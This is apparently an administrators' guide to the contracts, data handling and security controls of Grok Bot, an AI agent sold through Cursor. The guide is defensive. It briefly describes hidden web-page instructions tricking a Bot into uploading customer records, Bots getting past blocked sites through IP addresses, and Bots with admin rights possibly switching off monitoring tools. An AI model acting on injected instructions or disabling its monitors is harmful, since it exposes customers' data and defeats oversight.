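Anthropic can keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, according to a 27 November copy of *Zero data retention*, a page about its coding product. Anthropic describes this as its standard zero-retention policy, so Cursor's agreement probably has a similar term. Content can be flagged without any bad intent. A Bot that summarises a threatening letter for a legal team, or examines a suspicious attachment for IT staff, could trigger a check on material their company considers highly sensitive.

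#### Models outside the agreements

Anthropic's Fable models are the main exception to zero retention. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days for safety work, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic says in a related help page that it can keep the data longer for a safety investigation or to meet a legal duty. On its zero retention page, it lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as covered models, but not Opus 5.5, so zero retention is still available for Opus 5.5.

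Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* (November version) says that Anthropic stores Fable prompts and outputs for automatic and human reviews intended to prevent harm, but does not train on them. For Cursor's Enterprise customers and anyone with Privacy Mode on, requests to Fable models fail until someone approves the retention policy on the dashboard. For a team, that approval covers every member.

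Cursor does not explain whether an administrator who approves Fable for developers' difficult coding work also allows Grok Bot to send it an HR manager's request. xAI's security page indicates that model providers keep nothing, which suggests that Grok Bot doesn't use Fable, but the page may simply omit an exception for it. Until Cursor clarifies this, a company that needs zero retention for Grok Bot should leave the Fable approval off.

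Anthropic is also preparing an alternative for customers with strict privacy duties. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a scheme, to be phased in from autumn 2026, that lets organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The scheme is for Anthropic's commercial customers, and there is no indication that companies using Claude through Cursor can join it.

### The model providers' own terms

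When Grok Bot sends a request through Cursor's servers, Cursor is the model provider's customer. The provider's standard terms apply to the Grok Bot user only indirectly, through whatever Cursor has agreed to. For example, Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* gives its customers 15 days to object when Anthropic adds a sub-processor. That right would belong to Cursor, and a company using Grok Bot might never hear about the change.

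If a Bot signs in to a provider's website with an employee's account, the terms of that account apply. These may be consumer terms, which can differ from the business terms. For example, Anthropic's 30-day rule for covered models does not affect the Claude Free, Pro and Max plans. Under the Grok Bot Terms, Cursor accepts no responsibility for the security or operation of a third-party service that the customer connects.

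The same distinction would apply to Midjourney and Suno. If Cursor supplies them as sub-processors, its contracts with them must meet the DPA's standard for personal data. If the Bot uses an employee's account, the customer has to check that account's terms on retention, training and ownership, and whether the plan permits commercial use. A reviewer should not infer an image or music company's terms from Anthropic's zero-retention terms.

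The next table is current as of early December 2026 and assumes that Privacy Mode is on and requests go through Cursor. For SpaceXAI and Anthropic, the training and retention columns list promises by Cursor, SpaceXAI or Anthropic that customers cannot check.

| Provider | On the list? | Trains on the data? | Keeps the data? | Location | Main source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Very probably | No | No, except flagged material | US for enrolled teams, otherwise unconfirmed | xAI, 23 November 2026 |
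| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Very probably | No | No, except flagged material, probably for up to two years | US for enrolled teams if the model is eligible, otherwise unconfirmed | Anthropic, 27 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Fable models | Very probably | No | Yes, normally for 30 days | Unconfirmed | Cursor, 15 November 2026 |
| Midjourney | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None naming it for Grok Bot |
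| Suno | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None naming it for Grok Bot |

"Enrolled" refers to Cursor's US data residency programme for Enterprise customers, which keeps Grok Bot's model processing and storage in the United States. It adds 10% to the price of eligible models and can take up to two weeks to start. The programme does not cover connected apps. For other customers, the hosted computer is in the United States, but model providers may process prompts elsewhere.

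#### Ownership of what a Bot produces

The Master Services Agreement assigns Anysphere's rights in outputs to the customer. Anysphere can assign only the rights it has, so if an image or music provider kept some rights in its outputs, the customer would not acquire them through this clause. Other customers may receive similar or identical outputs, and the agreement gives the customer no rights over those.

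Anysphere also agrees to defend the customer if someone claims that an output infringes their intellectual property. This promise has several exclusions, including one for components that Anysphere did not create. That exclusion might apply to a picture from Midjourney and arguably to text from Claude, though the promise would then cover very little of what a Bot produces. The customer also loses this protection if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe, or if it had no lawful rights to the material the Bot worked from. A company that plans to publish images or music should have Anysphere confirm in writing that the promise covers them.

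### Data the customer must not send

The Master Services Agreement bars customers from sending data with special legal protection beyond the general rules for personal data, such as data covered by US health privacy law, financial privacy law or the payment card industry's security standard. The DPA separately bars sensitive or "special category" data, a legal term that includes information about health and religion. In a February 2026 copy of the Slack directory, Cursor's entry lists "no" for compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

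These bans are hard to follow with an agent. A developer chooses which code to open in an editor, but a Bot that sorts an inbox reads whatever arrives, which might include a sick note or a photographed bank card. A customer who gives the Bot access to the inbox may therefore break the contract without anyone deciding to share such data. The ban on card data is also awkward because SpaceXAI invites users to save payment cards in Vault.

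A customer that breaks the ban in the main agreement could face a large penalty, because the cap on liability does not apply. A company should therefore keep Bots away from HR, health and payment systems unless it has negotiated different terms.

### Who pays when a Bot makes a mistake

Under the Grok Bot Terms, the customer is responsible for almost everything a Bot does, even if nobody intended or authorised it. The terms call a Bot's actions "Agentic Actions", which include sending messages, running code, changing files and using other services. If a Bot emails the 300 customer records to the wrong mailing list, the customer has to deal with the consequences and normally cannot recover its losses from Cursor.

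The customer keeps this responsibility even when using approval prompts and Auto Review. In the Terms, Cursor describes them as aids that may miss harmful actions and accepts no liability when they do. The customer must also arrange suitable human review before a Bot makes payments, deletes data, contacts outsiders or enters legal commitments. An organisation that lets Bots take these actions without that review would be breaching the Terms.

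The customer has similar duties for meetings and calls. It must obtain any consent needed before a Bot records or transcribes a meeting. For phone calls, it is the legal caller and must cover Cursor's losses if someone brings a claim over a call.

The customer pays, with two exceptions. First, Cursor remains liable to the extent that its gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused the loss. Gross negligence means carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake, so a routine software fault would probably not qualify. Second, Cursor keeps its duties over personal data under the Terms. If Cursor or one of its sub-processors leaked the records, the DPA would apply, and it requires Cursor to report a breach to the customer within 48 hours.

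The line between those cases can be unclear. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that trick a Bot into uploading customer records to a stranger's site. Cursor could call the upload an Agentic Action and hold the customer responsible. The customer could reply that Cursor breached its duty under the DPA to keep personal data secure. The contract does not settle which argument would win.

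Even a successful claim might recover little. The main agreement limits each side's total liability to the fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and neither side can claim lost profits, lost data or indirect losses. The exceptions to the cap include gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the duty to defend intellectual property claims, but not ordinary breaches of the DPA. A company that had paid $60,000 over the year could therefore recover at most $60,000 for an ordinary data breach, even if it spent $600,000 on notifying the people affected and hiring investigators.

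The main agreement also describes beta services as unsuitable for production use and excludes all liability for them. Grok Bot began as a beta, and inference hooks, the Enterprise feature that checks prompts, were still in beta in late November. The Grok Bot Terms treat Grok Bot as part of the normal service, which suggests the exclusion no longer applies to the product as a whole. A customer should have Anysphere confirm this in the order form, because otherwise even the $60,000 could be in doubt.

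## Who chooses the model, and whether a company can restrict it

xAI says in its FAQ that users cannot pick the model and that Grok Bot picks one for each task. SpaceXAI has told administrators that their companies' restrictions on models do not apply to Grok Bot at all. Reports in November 2026 correctly said that users cannot pick a model, but they described company restrictions as only advisory, which was a fair description until late October.

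The model is chosen on Cursor's servers, but it is unclear which company sets the rules. On 23 October xAI still told administrators that "Cursor manages model selection". By 31 October Cursor had changed this to "Grok Bot manages model selection". The new wording probably doesn't reflect a technical change, because a diagram xAI published on 23 November still has the label "Cursor selects the model". Anysphere is the right company to ask who writes the routing rules, since a business customer's contract is with Anysphere.

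An unconfirmed report in August also described a hidden picker in Grok Bot with 33 models. Even if the report was accurate, the picker gave customers no dependable control. Developers often leave test menus in an app, and a choice made there has an effect only if the company's servers accept it. The list also wouldn't show that Grok Bot had sent customers' work to every model on it.

### How the allowlist lost its effect

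The model allowlist is the Cursor setting where an Enterprise administrator lists the models that members may use. If a client's contract names the AI companies that may handle the client's files, a company might use the allowlist to exclude a provider the contract doesn't name.

On 2 September Cursor answered "Can I restrict which models Grok Bot uses?" with "Partially". Grok Bot followed the allowlist by default, but Cursor did not guarantee this. In a copy of its security page from 25 October, xAI kept that wording and advised administrators to treat enforcement as "configuration dependent", but did not explain which configurations mattered. By 2 November the answer had become "No", and in a copy of the security FAQ from that day Cursor stated that the allowlist "does not govern Grok Bot".

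| Date of copy | Source | Does the allowlist apply? | Do usage records name the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Cursor | By default, without a guarantee | Yes |
| 25 October | xAI | By default, without a guarantee | Yes |
| 2 November | Cursor | No | Not stated |
| 23 November | xAI | No | No |

If SpaceXAI's and Cursor's sites changed together, the rewrite happened between 25 October and 2 November, about three weeks after Musk's post.

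Suppose a law firm has excluded Anthropic. Under the September wording, the firm could expect Grok Bot to avoid Claude most of the time, though it might use Claude during a failover, when the software switches to a backup because the first model is unavailable. The firm could then see this in its usage records. Under the November wording, Claude can handle every request from the firm, and the usage records will not show it. The allowlist still applies elsewhere in Cursor, so an administrator who sees it working in the code editor could wrongly assume that it also covers Bots.

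A member of the Grok Bot team wrote on 7 October that all Bots ran on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, yet on 25 October, before its rewrite, the security page still said the allowlist was honoured by default. If a company had excluded Anthropic, then probably either its Bots used another model or the allowlist had stopped working before the documentation changed. Such a company should ask Cursor which models served its requests from 7 October.

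### What an administrator accepts at setup

When an Enterprise administrator turns on Grok Bot, a setup window opens. According to xAI, it covers privacy mode, billing and model availability, and includes a prompt to accept the Grok Bot Terms. It also has an option to turn on Cloud Agents, the separate coding agents, if the team has them off. Teams with an allowlist see an acknowledgement that the allowlist does not apply to Grok Bot.

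The acknowledgement was weaker in September, when administrators accepted only that Grok Bot "may not follow the list". xAI does not mention showing the new acknowledgement to existing teams. An administrator who agreed to occasional exceptions in September may therefore now have no restriction, without having seen a new warning.

Accepting the acknowledgement would make it harder to complain to Cursor later that Grok Bot ignored the allowlist, but it does not change what the company has promised its own clients. The person who accepts it may be an IT administrator who has never read those promises, so whoever manages the client contracts should approve this step and keep a dated screenshot.

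Self-serve Teams customers have neither the allowlist, which is an Enterprise feature, nor a switch to turn Grok Bot off.

In every version, SpaceXAI has advised companies whose contracts restrict sub-processors to contact the Cursor account team. Cursor has no setting that excludes a provider, so the team may have little to suggest beyond keeping Grok Bot away from the affected work. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can do this by giving access only to certain groups. The law firm could leave out everyone who works for the client in question.

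### Other settings that do not exclude a provider

Blocking Anthropic's website in the network policy could stop a Bot from visiting the site, but it would not keep prompts from reaching Claude. The policy covers the hosted computer's browser and commands and, in some modes, connected apps, but Cursor's servers send the prompts to model providers.

A Team Rule such as "never use Claude" would probably fail as well. Team Rules are instructions that a Bot follows while it works, so they take effect only after a model has processed them. By then, Cursor's servers have already chosen the model and sent it the prompt.

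Cursor's US data residency programme might indirectly limit which models are used, because it supports only some of them. However, a provider that the customer wants to exclude could still receive the data if it has an eligible model in the United States.

### What a customer can find out afterwards

In September, Cursor told customers that usage analytics showed which model served each request, including failovers. The customer in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* had already noticed the switching between Claude and Grok in such records.

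On 10 October, The Stochastic Parrot found a Cursor help article stating that Grok Bot did not show the underlying model. This contradicted SpaceXAI's security page, which still described analytics that showed it. The 23 November version of the security page removed the contradiction by stating that usage and spending pages now record the activity as Grok Bot usage, without naming the model.

SpaceXAI has not explained the change. One possible reason is that the price per token stopped depending on the model, so the model no longer had to appear on the bill. But a company may still need the model's name for a security investigation.

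None of the other records available to enterprise customers appears to fill this gap. The audit log covers events such as the creation of a Bot or a change in access. The Conversation Insights page sorts conversations only by type of work and level of automation. Action Recording, the most detailed record, is off by default and keeps entries for 90 days. It logs commands, visited pages, app calls and work that a Bot hands to other agents, but not the content of messages.

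In the launch pack example, Action Recording could show that a Bot searched the Zoho customer database, and when. It would not show which company's model received the 300 records, at least according to the administrators' guide. The guide refers to a technical reference that lists every field customers can export, and a reviewer should check whether any of them identifies the model.

On 23 October xAI also described an optional export that sent the text of prompts and replies to the customer's own logging system and could include the inputs and results of connector calls. The description is missing from Cursor's copy of 31 October and from xAI's guide of 12 November. SpaceXAI may have withdrawn the feature or only moved its description. After a leak, the export would show what a provider might have received, so an Enterprise customer should ask whether it still exists.

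Asking the Bot is not a reliable alternative. A language model often lacks information about which model it is, and the model that answers may not be the one that did the work.

Cursor very probably still knows which models serve each user's requests. It showed customers this information until the autumn, and it would need records to check what outside providers charge. An Enterprise customer could negotiate the right to a list of the models that served a given user over a given period. The contract should also set how long Cursor keeps the records, because Cursor can't provide the list once it has deleted them. Customers who used Grok Bot before November should check whether their older usage records still name the models, and save a copy if they do.

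### The exception for Cloud Agents

Users can still choose the model when a Bot hands coding work to a Cloud Agent, by setting a default or naming one in the request. Cursor said in a forum reply that the agent also appears on its agents page, alongside agents the user started by hand.

This work counts against the user's Cursor plan, not the Grok Bot allowance, so the choice of model can affect the bill. According to Cursor's *Available models*, plans include usage of Cursor's own models, including Grok 4.7, but Cursor charges list price for outside models.

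The allowlist probably applies to Cloud Agents, but neither company confirms it. xAI says that delegated work runs "under your existing Cloud Agent controls". If the allowlist limits an agent a developer starts by hand, it should also limit one a Bot starts. But Cursor could argue that Grok Bot's exemption extends to the work it delegates.

An administrator can test this without real data by excluding a model, asking a Bot to start a Cloud Agent with that model by name, and checking the result on the agents page. A refusal would indicate that the allowlist covers the agent's main model. It would not show whether the list also covers the helper agents that a Cloud Agent can start on other models, so the administrator should ask Cursor about those.

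Even a fully effective allowlist would leave a gap, because the customer cannot restrict the model the Bot uses to write the agent's instructions and read its report. Suppose a company allows only Grok for its source code, and a Cloud Agent on Grok 4.7 fixes a bug. If the report quotes the corrected code and Claude is serving the Bot when it reads the report, Anthropic receives the code. Developers can avoid this by starting the agent in Cursor themselves, or the administrator can turn off delegation from Grok Bot.

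### Why the mix of models can change

xAI warns in its November security page that the mix of models Grok Bot uses can change over time, with "no fixed vendor set guaranteed". A customer who learns which models it uses today therefore cannot assume that it will keep using them.

Suppliers can also affect which models are used. After OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, IDC (2026), a market research firm, predicted that Cursor would depend more on Anthropic and that SpaceX would face more pressure to improve Grok. Musk's post about Opus 5.5 followed about a month later. SpaceXAI has also been preparing its own replacement, Grok 4.7, which it trained jointly with Cursor, partly to work with the Grok Bot "harness", the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. That training makes Grok 4.7 an obvious candidate for more of Grok Bot's work, so Anthropic's share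 of requests could fall as easily as rise.

Cost is another pressure. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* reported on 2 November that SpaceXAI had cut users' allowances. Musk told a user who had reached the weekly limit four days early, "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue."

One customer's figures make this plausible. In *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, an undated forum thread, a Cursor Pro user reported $69.94 of Grok Bot usage, which the app showed as 35% of the weekly allowance. The full allowance would have been worth about $200 a week, or roughly $870 a month. The same plan included $20 a month for choosing particular models in the Cursor editor. The $200 is the usage's listed value, not SpaceXAI's cost, and many customers would not use it all. Still, a few heavy users could easily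 cost the company more than they paid.

Besides cutting allowances, SpaceXAI could save money by sending more requests to cheaper models. There is no evidence that it has done so, but customers would have no direct way to tell if it did.

### What one large task costs on each model

Suppose a Bot reads a long series of documents and writes a report, using 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. A large input is normal for an agent that resends its history with each request. If Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the task costs $8 for input and $2 for output, or $10 in total.

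Axios reported that Grok 4.5 cost $2 and $6 per million tokens when it came out in July. The current model, Grok 4.7, appears to cost the same. APIYI, a reseller, lists one price for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and Cursor confirms that 4.7 costs the same as 4.6. At those prices, the task costs $4 plus $0.60, or $4.60.

Some uses of Grok cost more than others. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, listed Grok 4.5 at $2 to $4 for input and $6 to $18 for output. The log does not include a reason for the range, but the higher prices may be for a faster version.

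| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $10.00 |
| Grok, lowest price | $2 | $6 | $4.60 |
| Grok, highest price in July | $4 | $18 | $9.80 |

At its lowest price, Grok costs less than half as much as Opus 5.5, but at its highest, the difference is only 20 cents. This comparison assumes both models need the same number of tokens. If Grok needed three attempts where Opus needed one, it would cost $13.80, more than Opus.

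These are list prices. SpaceXAI runs Grok itself, so its cost for the task is probably below $4.60, but it has to pay Anthropic for Claude, perhaps at a discount. SpaceXAI may therefore save more by using Grok than the table shows.

In September the price depended on which model did the work, so the customer paid the extra $5.40 when a task went to Opus. Since the billing change, the price per token no longer depends on the model, which gives SpaceXAI a reason to use Grok whenever the results seem good enough. That may suit a company that wants to keep its data away from outside providers, but it may not suit one that chose Grok Bot because of Claude.

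Customers can still pay more when the model changes, because one model may use more tokens than another for the same task. According to Cursor's *Plans and billing*, older Teams plans allow extra paid usage by default once the weekly allowance runs out. Administrators can set a monthly limit, but a Bot that is already working can exceed it to finish its task. Grok Bot has no separate spending cap.

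### The case for automatic choice, and the case against

Cursor has defended automatic model choice in Auto, a similar feature of its code editor. According to Cursor's documentation, quoted in a reply in the forum thread *Which Models used in Auto mode?*, Auto selects the model that best fits the task and is most reliable under current demand. The same reasons apply to Grok Bot. Most office workers have no time to compare models, and a better model may appear within weeks of their choice. A routine that runs at 3 a.m. also needs an automatic backup in case a provider's service fails. When a supplier leaves, as OpenAI did, the software can switch models without each user changing a setting.

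The main practical objection is that a test may not predict later results, because the model could change. If an accounts department tries a Bot on 50 sample invoices and finds no errors, it still does not know which model processed them or whether the same model will process next month's invoices. If errors appear later, the department cannot tell whether a new model caused them. Repeating the test every few weeks limits the problem, but the model could still change the day after a test.

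A company's need to exclude a provider is a stronger objection to automatic choice, but the software could meet that need by picking the best model from those the company allows, which is roughly what Cursor described in September. The reasons for automatic choice justify hiding the picker from users, but not ignoring an administrator's allowlist.

Companies cannot currently exclude a provider from Grok Bot. SpaceXAI could argue that Grok Bot has too few providers for exclusions to work well. If SpaceXAI and Anthropic are the only suppliers of text models, a company that excludes Anthropic has no outside backup when Grok fails. Some companies would still accept more interruptions to keep a promise to a client.

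According to the reply in the Auto thread, users of Cursor's code editor could not block a single model either, although many had asked to, and the team was working on better controls. The reply is undated and concerns only the editor, so it is not a commitment to add such controls to Grok Bot. For now, a company that must keep certain material from a provider on the sub-processor list has to keep that material out of Grok Bot.

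## Setting the controls that can be enforced

Administrators can control who uses Grok Bot, what its Bots can reach and what Cursor records, but they cannot exclude a model provider. In its Enterprise post, SpaceXAI called the product "secure by default", meaning that each user's environment is separate and a Bot starts without access to any accounts. Most of the other defaults are permissive. A new Enterprise team has no website restrictions, no record of what Bots do and no lock on Auto Review, so an administrator has to set these controls before inviting anyone.

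### What self-serve Teams customers lack

On a self-serve Teams plan, Grok Bot is on for every member and has no off switch. According to xAI's administrators' guide of 12 November, it stays off only for teams on Privacy Mode (Legacy) and teams on an older plan that charges by request. A team could in principle use the Legacy setting to block Grok Bot, but that setting applies to the whole team and may affect Cursor's code editor. xAI does not say in the guide whether a team can still switch to it.

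Blocking Grok Bot on the company network is not reliable either. According to Cursor's security FAQ, if a web gateway blocks the hosted computers' addresses, the app loses its link to the computer but chat may keep working. Staff could still send prompts and attachments.

Teams administrators can write Team Rules, choose which connectors members may use, turn off Cloud Agents and stop Bots from working on members' own machines. They cannot restrict websites, enforce Auto Review, check prompts with inference hooks or see an audit log. Tech Dev Notes recorded on 3 September that Cursor had already marked the network controls, Action Recording and the off switch as Enterprise only, and enforced Auto Review followed a week later.

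### The on/off switch and group access

On the Enterprise plan, Grok Bot is off until an administrator turns it on in the Cursor dashboard. The administrator can then open it to everyone or limit it to chosen groups. Turning it off blocks every member but leaves their hosted computers in place, with their files and logins, so a company that stops using Grok Bot has to delete the computers separately.

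Members sign in with their Cursor accounts, through the company's own sign-in system if it has connected one. The company can use that system to allow sign-in only from devices it manages. This does not restrict the hosted computer, which keeps working after the user has signed in.

The Slack Workspace Access setting lets people in the company's Slack workspace use some Team Bots even if they are not on the Cursor team. It is on by default, but it never includes Slack guests or channels shared with other companies. An administrator who limits Grok Bot to one department should turn it off. The access controls do not cover employees who use Grok Bot through a personal subscription, so the company would have to block that use on its devices or forbid it in its policy.

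When someone leaves, terminating their hosted computer ends the current work but not their access. The administrator also has to either remove the person from the team or turn off Grok Bot for their group, and end their sessions in the company's sign-in system.

### Privacy Mode

Privacy Mode is available on Teams and Enterprise and is on by default for teams. An administrator should confirm that it is on in Team Settings and lock it so members cannot turn it off. If Cursor's servers cannot verify the setting, they treat the data as unavailable for training.

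The setting limits training and retention but does not affect which provider receives a prompt. If the team uses Privacy Mode (Legacy), whoever chose it should approve the change before the administrator enables Grok Bot.

An administrator can test the Privacy Mode lock by trying to turn Privacy Mode off from a member's account, but no test available to a customer can show that a provider has not trained on the data.

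### Connector policy

The connector policy determines which outside apps Bots can connect to. It is available on both plans, but the stricter form, a list of approved MCP servers, is Enterprise only. Grok Bot uses the team's existing Cursor connector list. If developers have approved a database connector for Cursor, every Bot can use it too, so the administrator should review the list before turning Grok Bot on.

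Blocking a connector does not block the app's website. If an administrator blocks the Google Drive connector, a Bot can still open Drive in its browser and use the member's login. Preventing this requires the network policy, which Teams customers do not have.

A related setting, Allow Shared Logins, lets the managers of a Team Bot share their own app logins with everyone who uses the bot. It is off by default and should normally stay off, because turning it on could let a junior employee read or change whatever the manager can.

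### Network policy

The network policy limits which websites and servers the hosted computers can reach. Only Enterprise customers have it. Administrators can choose from four modes:

- **Allow everything.** This is the default.
- **Allow everything except blocked sites.** The company can block up to 50 sites across the team and all its groups.
- **Cursor's defaults plus an allowlist.** Computers can reach a standard set of destinations and any that the company adds.
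- **Allowlist only.** Computers can reach the company's list and the few addresses they need to function.

The blocked-sites mode is the weakest of the three restrictions. xAI calls it "best effort, not a security boundary" on its security page of 23 November, because a Bot can get past it by using a site's IP address instead of its domain name. Companies with sensitive data should use an allowlist.

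Even an allowlist controls only which sites a Bot can reach. If the list includes a file-sharing site that staff need, a Bot may be able to upload a file there to someone else's account. The policy also does not cover Cloud Agents, which have their own network settings. A Bot on a restricted computer could hand work to a coding agent with wider access, unless the administrator also restricts those agents or turns delegation off.

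#### Whether it can block a model provider

Cursor's servers, not the hosted computer, send prompts to model providers, so blocking Anthropic's domains in the network policy probably won't stop prompts from reaching Claude.

xAI's list of what a block covers includes commands, the browser, connected apps and the tool that fetches web pages, but not model calls. For checking what reaches a model, xAI directs administrators to inference hooks. The list is better evidence of whether a block covers model calls than the location of the servers, because Cursor can apply the policy to some traffic from its own servers, as it does for connected apps in the blocked-sites mode.

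An administrator can check this by putting a test account on the allowlist-only mode, leaving every AI company off the list and asking a Bot a question. If the Bot answers, a model received the prompt even though the company had approved no model provider. The provider might be among the addresses Cursor always permits, but the company still could not block it.

#### The gap for connected apps

Connected apps also communicate with Cursor's servers, so an allowlist does not cover them by default. Suppose a company's allowlist contains only two research websites. A Bot can still post to Slack if the company's connector policy permits it.

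The "Apply to MCP servers" switch closes this gap. It is off by default and appears only in the two allowlist modes. When it is on, Cursor blocks any connected app whose addresses are not on the list. The administrator should add the addresses of approved connectors before turning it on, or those connectors will stop working. The less strict blocked-sites mode covers connected apps automatically.

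A network policy cannot distinguish between connectors that share an address. Outlook, OneDrive and Microsoft Teams all use the same one, so the policy cannot allow Outlook and block OneDrive. The connector policy can do that, but only for the whole team.

### Inference hooks

An inference hook sends each model request to a security server that the company runs itself or buys from a vendor. The server allows or denies the request before the model runs. Hooks are in beta and available to all Enterprise customers, but an administrator has to set them up.

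A hook is the only control that lets a company check the text going to a model, including the web pages and app results that a Bot adds to the prompt. Companies often use a gateway that decrypts web traffic to look for confidential data, but xAI tells customers to exempt Cursor's domains from that inspection, so the gateway cannot read what staff send to Grok Bot.

New hooks start in Shadow mode, in which Cursor records the server's denials in the audit log but lets the requests through. A company can use this mode to find rules that would block legitimate work, but the hook won't block any requests until the company changes the mode.

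Cursor signs each request. A signature normally lets the receiving server confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Without that check, an outsider who found the server's address could send it false requests.

xAI's security page leaves the request format to a separate technical page and does not state how signing works or what happens if the security server fails to answer. It also does not state whether a request names the model that will receive it.

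#### What Anthropic's version suggests

Anthropic offers its own customers a feature with the same name. A reviewer can use its details to decide what to ask Cursor, but not to determine how Grok Bot's version works, because the two are separate products.

Before each model request, Anthropic sends the security server a structured message and waits a limited time for a verdict. It signs the message once the customer has created a signing secret. Customers can turn on a second check that runs when the model asks to use a tool. Grok Bot's hooks check only what goes into the model, so Auto Review and the network policy still have to control the bot's actions.

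According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, customers can choose whether to block a request or let it through unchecked if the server does not answer in time. Blocking protects the data but stops everyone's work during an outage. If requests go through unchecked, people can keep working, but the control is gone, possibly without anyone noticing. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server and applies the customer's choice to every request until the server recovers.

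Anthropic also warns that each request contains the whole conversation, so a message the server denied is sent to the server again with every later message. Grok Bot may have the same problem if it resends history. A user who pasted a forbidden client name would then have to start a new conversation.

Hooks can also slow tasks down. If a task involves 40 model requests and the security server takes half a second for each, the task takes 20 seconds longer. If the server belongs to a vendor, that vendor receives every prompt, and the reviewer has to approve it too.

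#### Whether a hook can exclude a provider

If the request does not name the destination model, a hook can filter content but cannot block a particular provider. For example, the server could deny every prompt containing a client's name, but it could not deny only those going to Anthropic.

If the request does name the model, the server could deny every request addressed to Claude. Grok Bot might then try another model or stop, but its behavior in this case is not documented. The Grok Bot team member's post in October suggested that Claude handles most requests. If so, denying those requests could make the product nearly useless.

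An Enterprise customer can use a hook in Shadow mode to check whether the request includes the model's name. An administrator sends a Bot some invented data and reads the request that arrives at the security server. The request should also show how much conversation history, memory and app data goes into a prompt, which SpaceXAI has not published. Until a company has run this test or has a written answer from Cursor, it should assume that hooks cannot exclude a provider.

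### Enforced Auto Review

Auto Review is on by default, but members can turn it off. Enterprise administrators can prevent this by turning on Enforce Auto-review, which is off by default. This setting matters most for Team Bots in chats where nobody can answer an approval request, because those Bots otherwise run without Auto Review.

The administrator can also add team rules that make Bots ask before certain actions, such as sending external email. These rules apply only while enforcement is on. Members can add stricter rules but cannot weaken the team's.

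Approval rules can interrupt unattended work. According to xAI's users' guide, an approval request from a routine or other background work expires after 30 minutes. If a routine requests approval at 3 a.m., that step will be left undone unless someone approves it by 3:30. A request that started from a chat message does not expire on a timer.

Auto Review does not check everything. For example, it skips changes to a Bot's memory and to most settings. It is also a model and can make mistakes, so it should supplement the network policy, not replace it.

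### Work on members' own machines

Bots can run commands and read files on a member's own computer through the desktop app. Administrators on both plans can limit this to "Ask every time" or "Never allow". The team default, "Always allow", leaves the choice to each member, whose own default is to ask every time.

xAI recommends "Never allow" unless Bots have a specific reason to use members' machines. This also limits a Bot's use of apps on a member's phone. It does not stop a member from attaching a local file to a message, and it does not affect the cloud computer.

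A separate Enterprise setting determines whether a Bot's web traffic can go through a member's computer, which makes the traffic appear to come from the company's network. By default, members decide. Companies that trust requests from their own network addresses should turn this routing off, because they could otherwise end up trusting a Bot's requests too.

### Action Recording and log export

Enterprise customers have an audit log for administrative events and Action Recording for what Bots do. Once an administrator turns on Action Recording, it logs each action and whether Auto Review, a hook or the member allowed or refused it.

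These records do not appear on the audit log page. To receive them, a company has to set up an export to its own logging system through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs. Cursor keeps its copy for 90 days, so a company that discovers a leak after four months will need the exported copy.

Neither log blocks any activity. Action Recording keeps the addresses and titles of visited web pages but removes search terms, so an investigator could see that a Bot opened a page at a given time but not necessarily what it searched for.

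Companies that also want outside monitoring can use a tool from Runlayer, a security vendor, that runs on the hosted computer and reports the commands a Bot uses. On its monitor-only path, the tool can raise an alert but cannot block anything. Its "command hooks" differ from inference hooks and do not check prompts. Enterprise administrators can install the tool for everyone, but other customers must set it up for each member.

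By default, Bots can run commands with full administrator rights on their own computers, so a Bot could probably switch off a monitoring tool. Enterprise customers should turn off the "Allow Sudo on Bot Computers" setting before installing one.

#### Automatic deletion

Enterprise administrators can have Cursor delete old messages and unused computers after 30 to 365 days, and unused Bots after 60 to 365 days. Deleting messages daily limits what a later breach of Cursor could expose, but it does not remove data that a model provider has already received. Users get no warning before their messages are deleted, so they can lose anything they haven't saved elsewhere.

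### US data residency

Enterprise customers have to ask their account team to enrol them in Cursor's US data residency programme. The programme affects where a model provider processes a prompt, but it does not let the customer choose the provider.

Other regions have no equivalent setting, and all customers' hosted computers are in the United States. A European company therefore cannot use this setting to keep data in Europe, which matters for the law on international transfers. Customers also cannot test the location from their dashboards, so they should get written confirmation of when the setting takes effect, which models it covers and any exclusions.

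### An example: a company of 300 people

A hypothetical consultancy has 300 staff on the Enterprise plan. Sixty of them handle confidential client records, which the company keeps in OneDrive. The other 240 work in sales, marketing and operations. The records contain none of the health or card data that Cursor's contract bans, and no client has ruled out a listed provider. The consultancy wants the 60 to use Bots for public research and drafting without giving Bots the records.

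Except for the network policy, group settings can only loosen the team's settings. The consultancy therefore sets strict values for the whole team and loosens some of them for the 240.

For most settings, someone who belongs to both groups gets the more permissive of the two groups' values. For the network policy, the more restrictive group policy applies. The consultancy should therefore give the records group its own network policy, even if it is identical to the team's. Otherwise the other group's looser policy would probably be the only group policy that applies to that person. The simplest solution is to ensure that no one belongs to both groups.

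The connector policy can't be set per group, so using it to block OneDrive would block it for all 300 people. The consultancy instead leaves Microsoft's address off the records group's allowlist and turns on the "Apply to MCP servers" setting. The 60 people in that group also lose the Outlook connector, because it uses the same address, but the other 240 keep both.

| Setting | 60 records staff | 240 other staff | Test |
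|---|---|---|---|
| Group access | On | On | Sign in from an account in neither group. The app should refuse access. |
| Slack Workspace Access | Off | Off | Message a Team Bot from a Slack account outside the Cursor team. It should not respond. |
| Privacy Mode | On and locked | On and locked | Try to turn it off as a member. |
| Connector policy | Approved apps only | Approved apps only | Look for a blocked app. It should appear as disabled by the administrator. |
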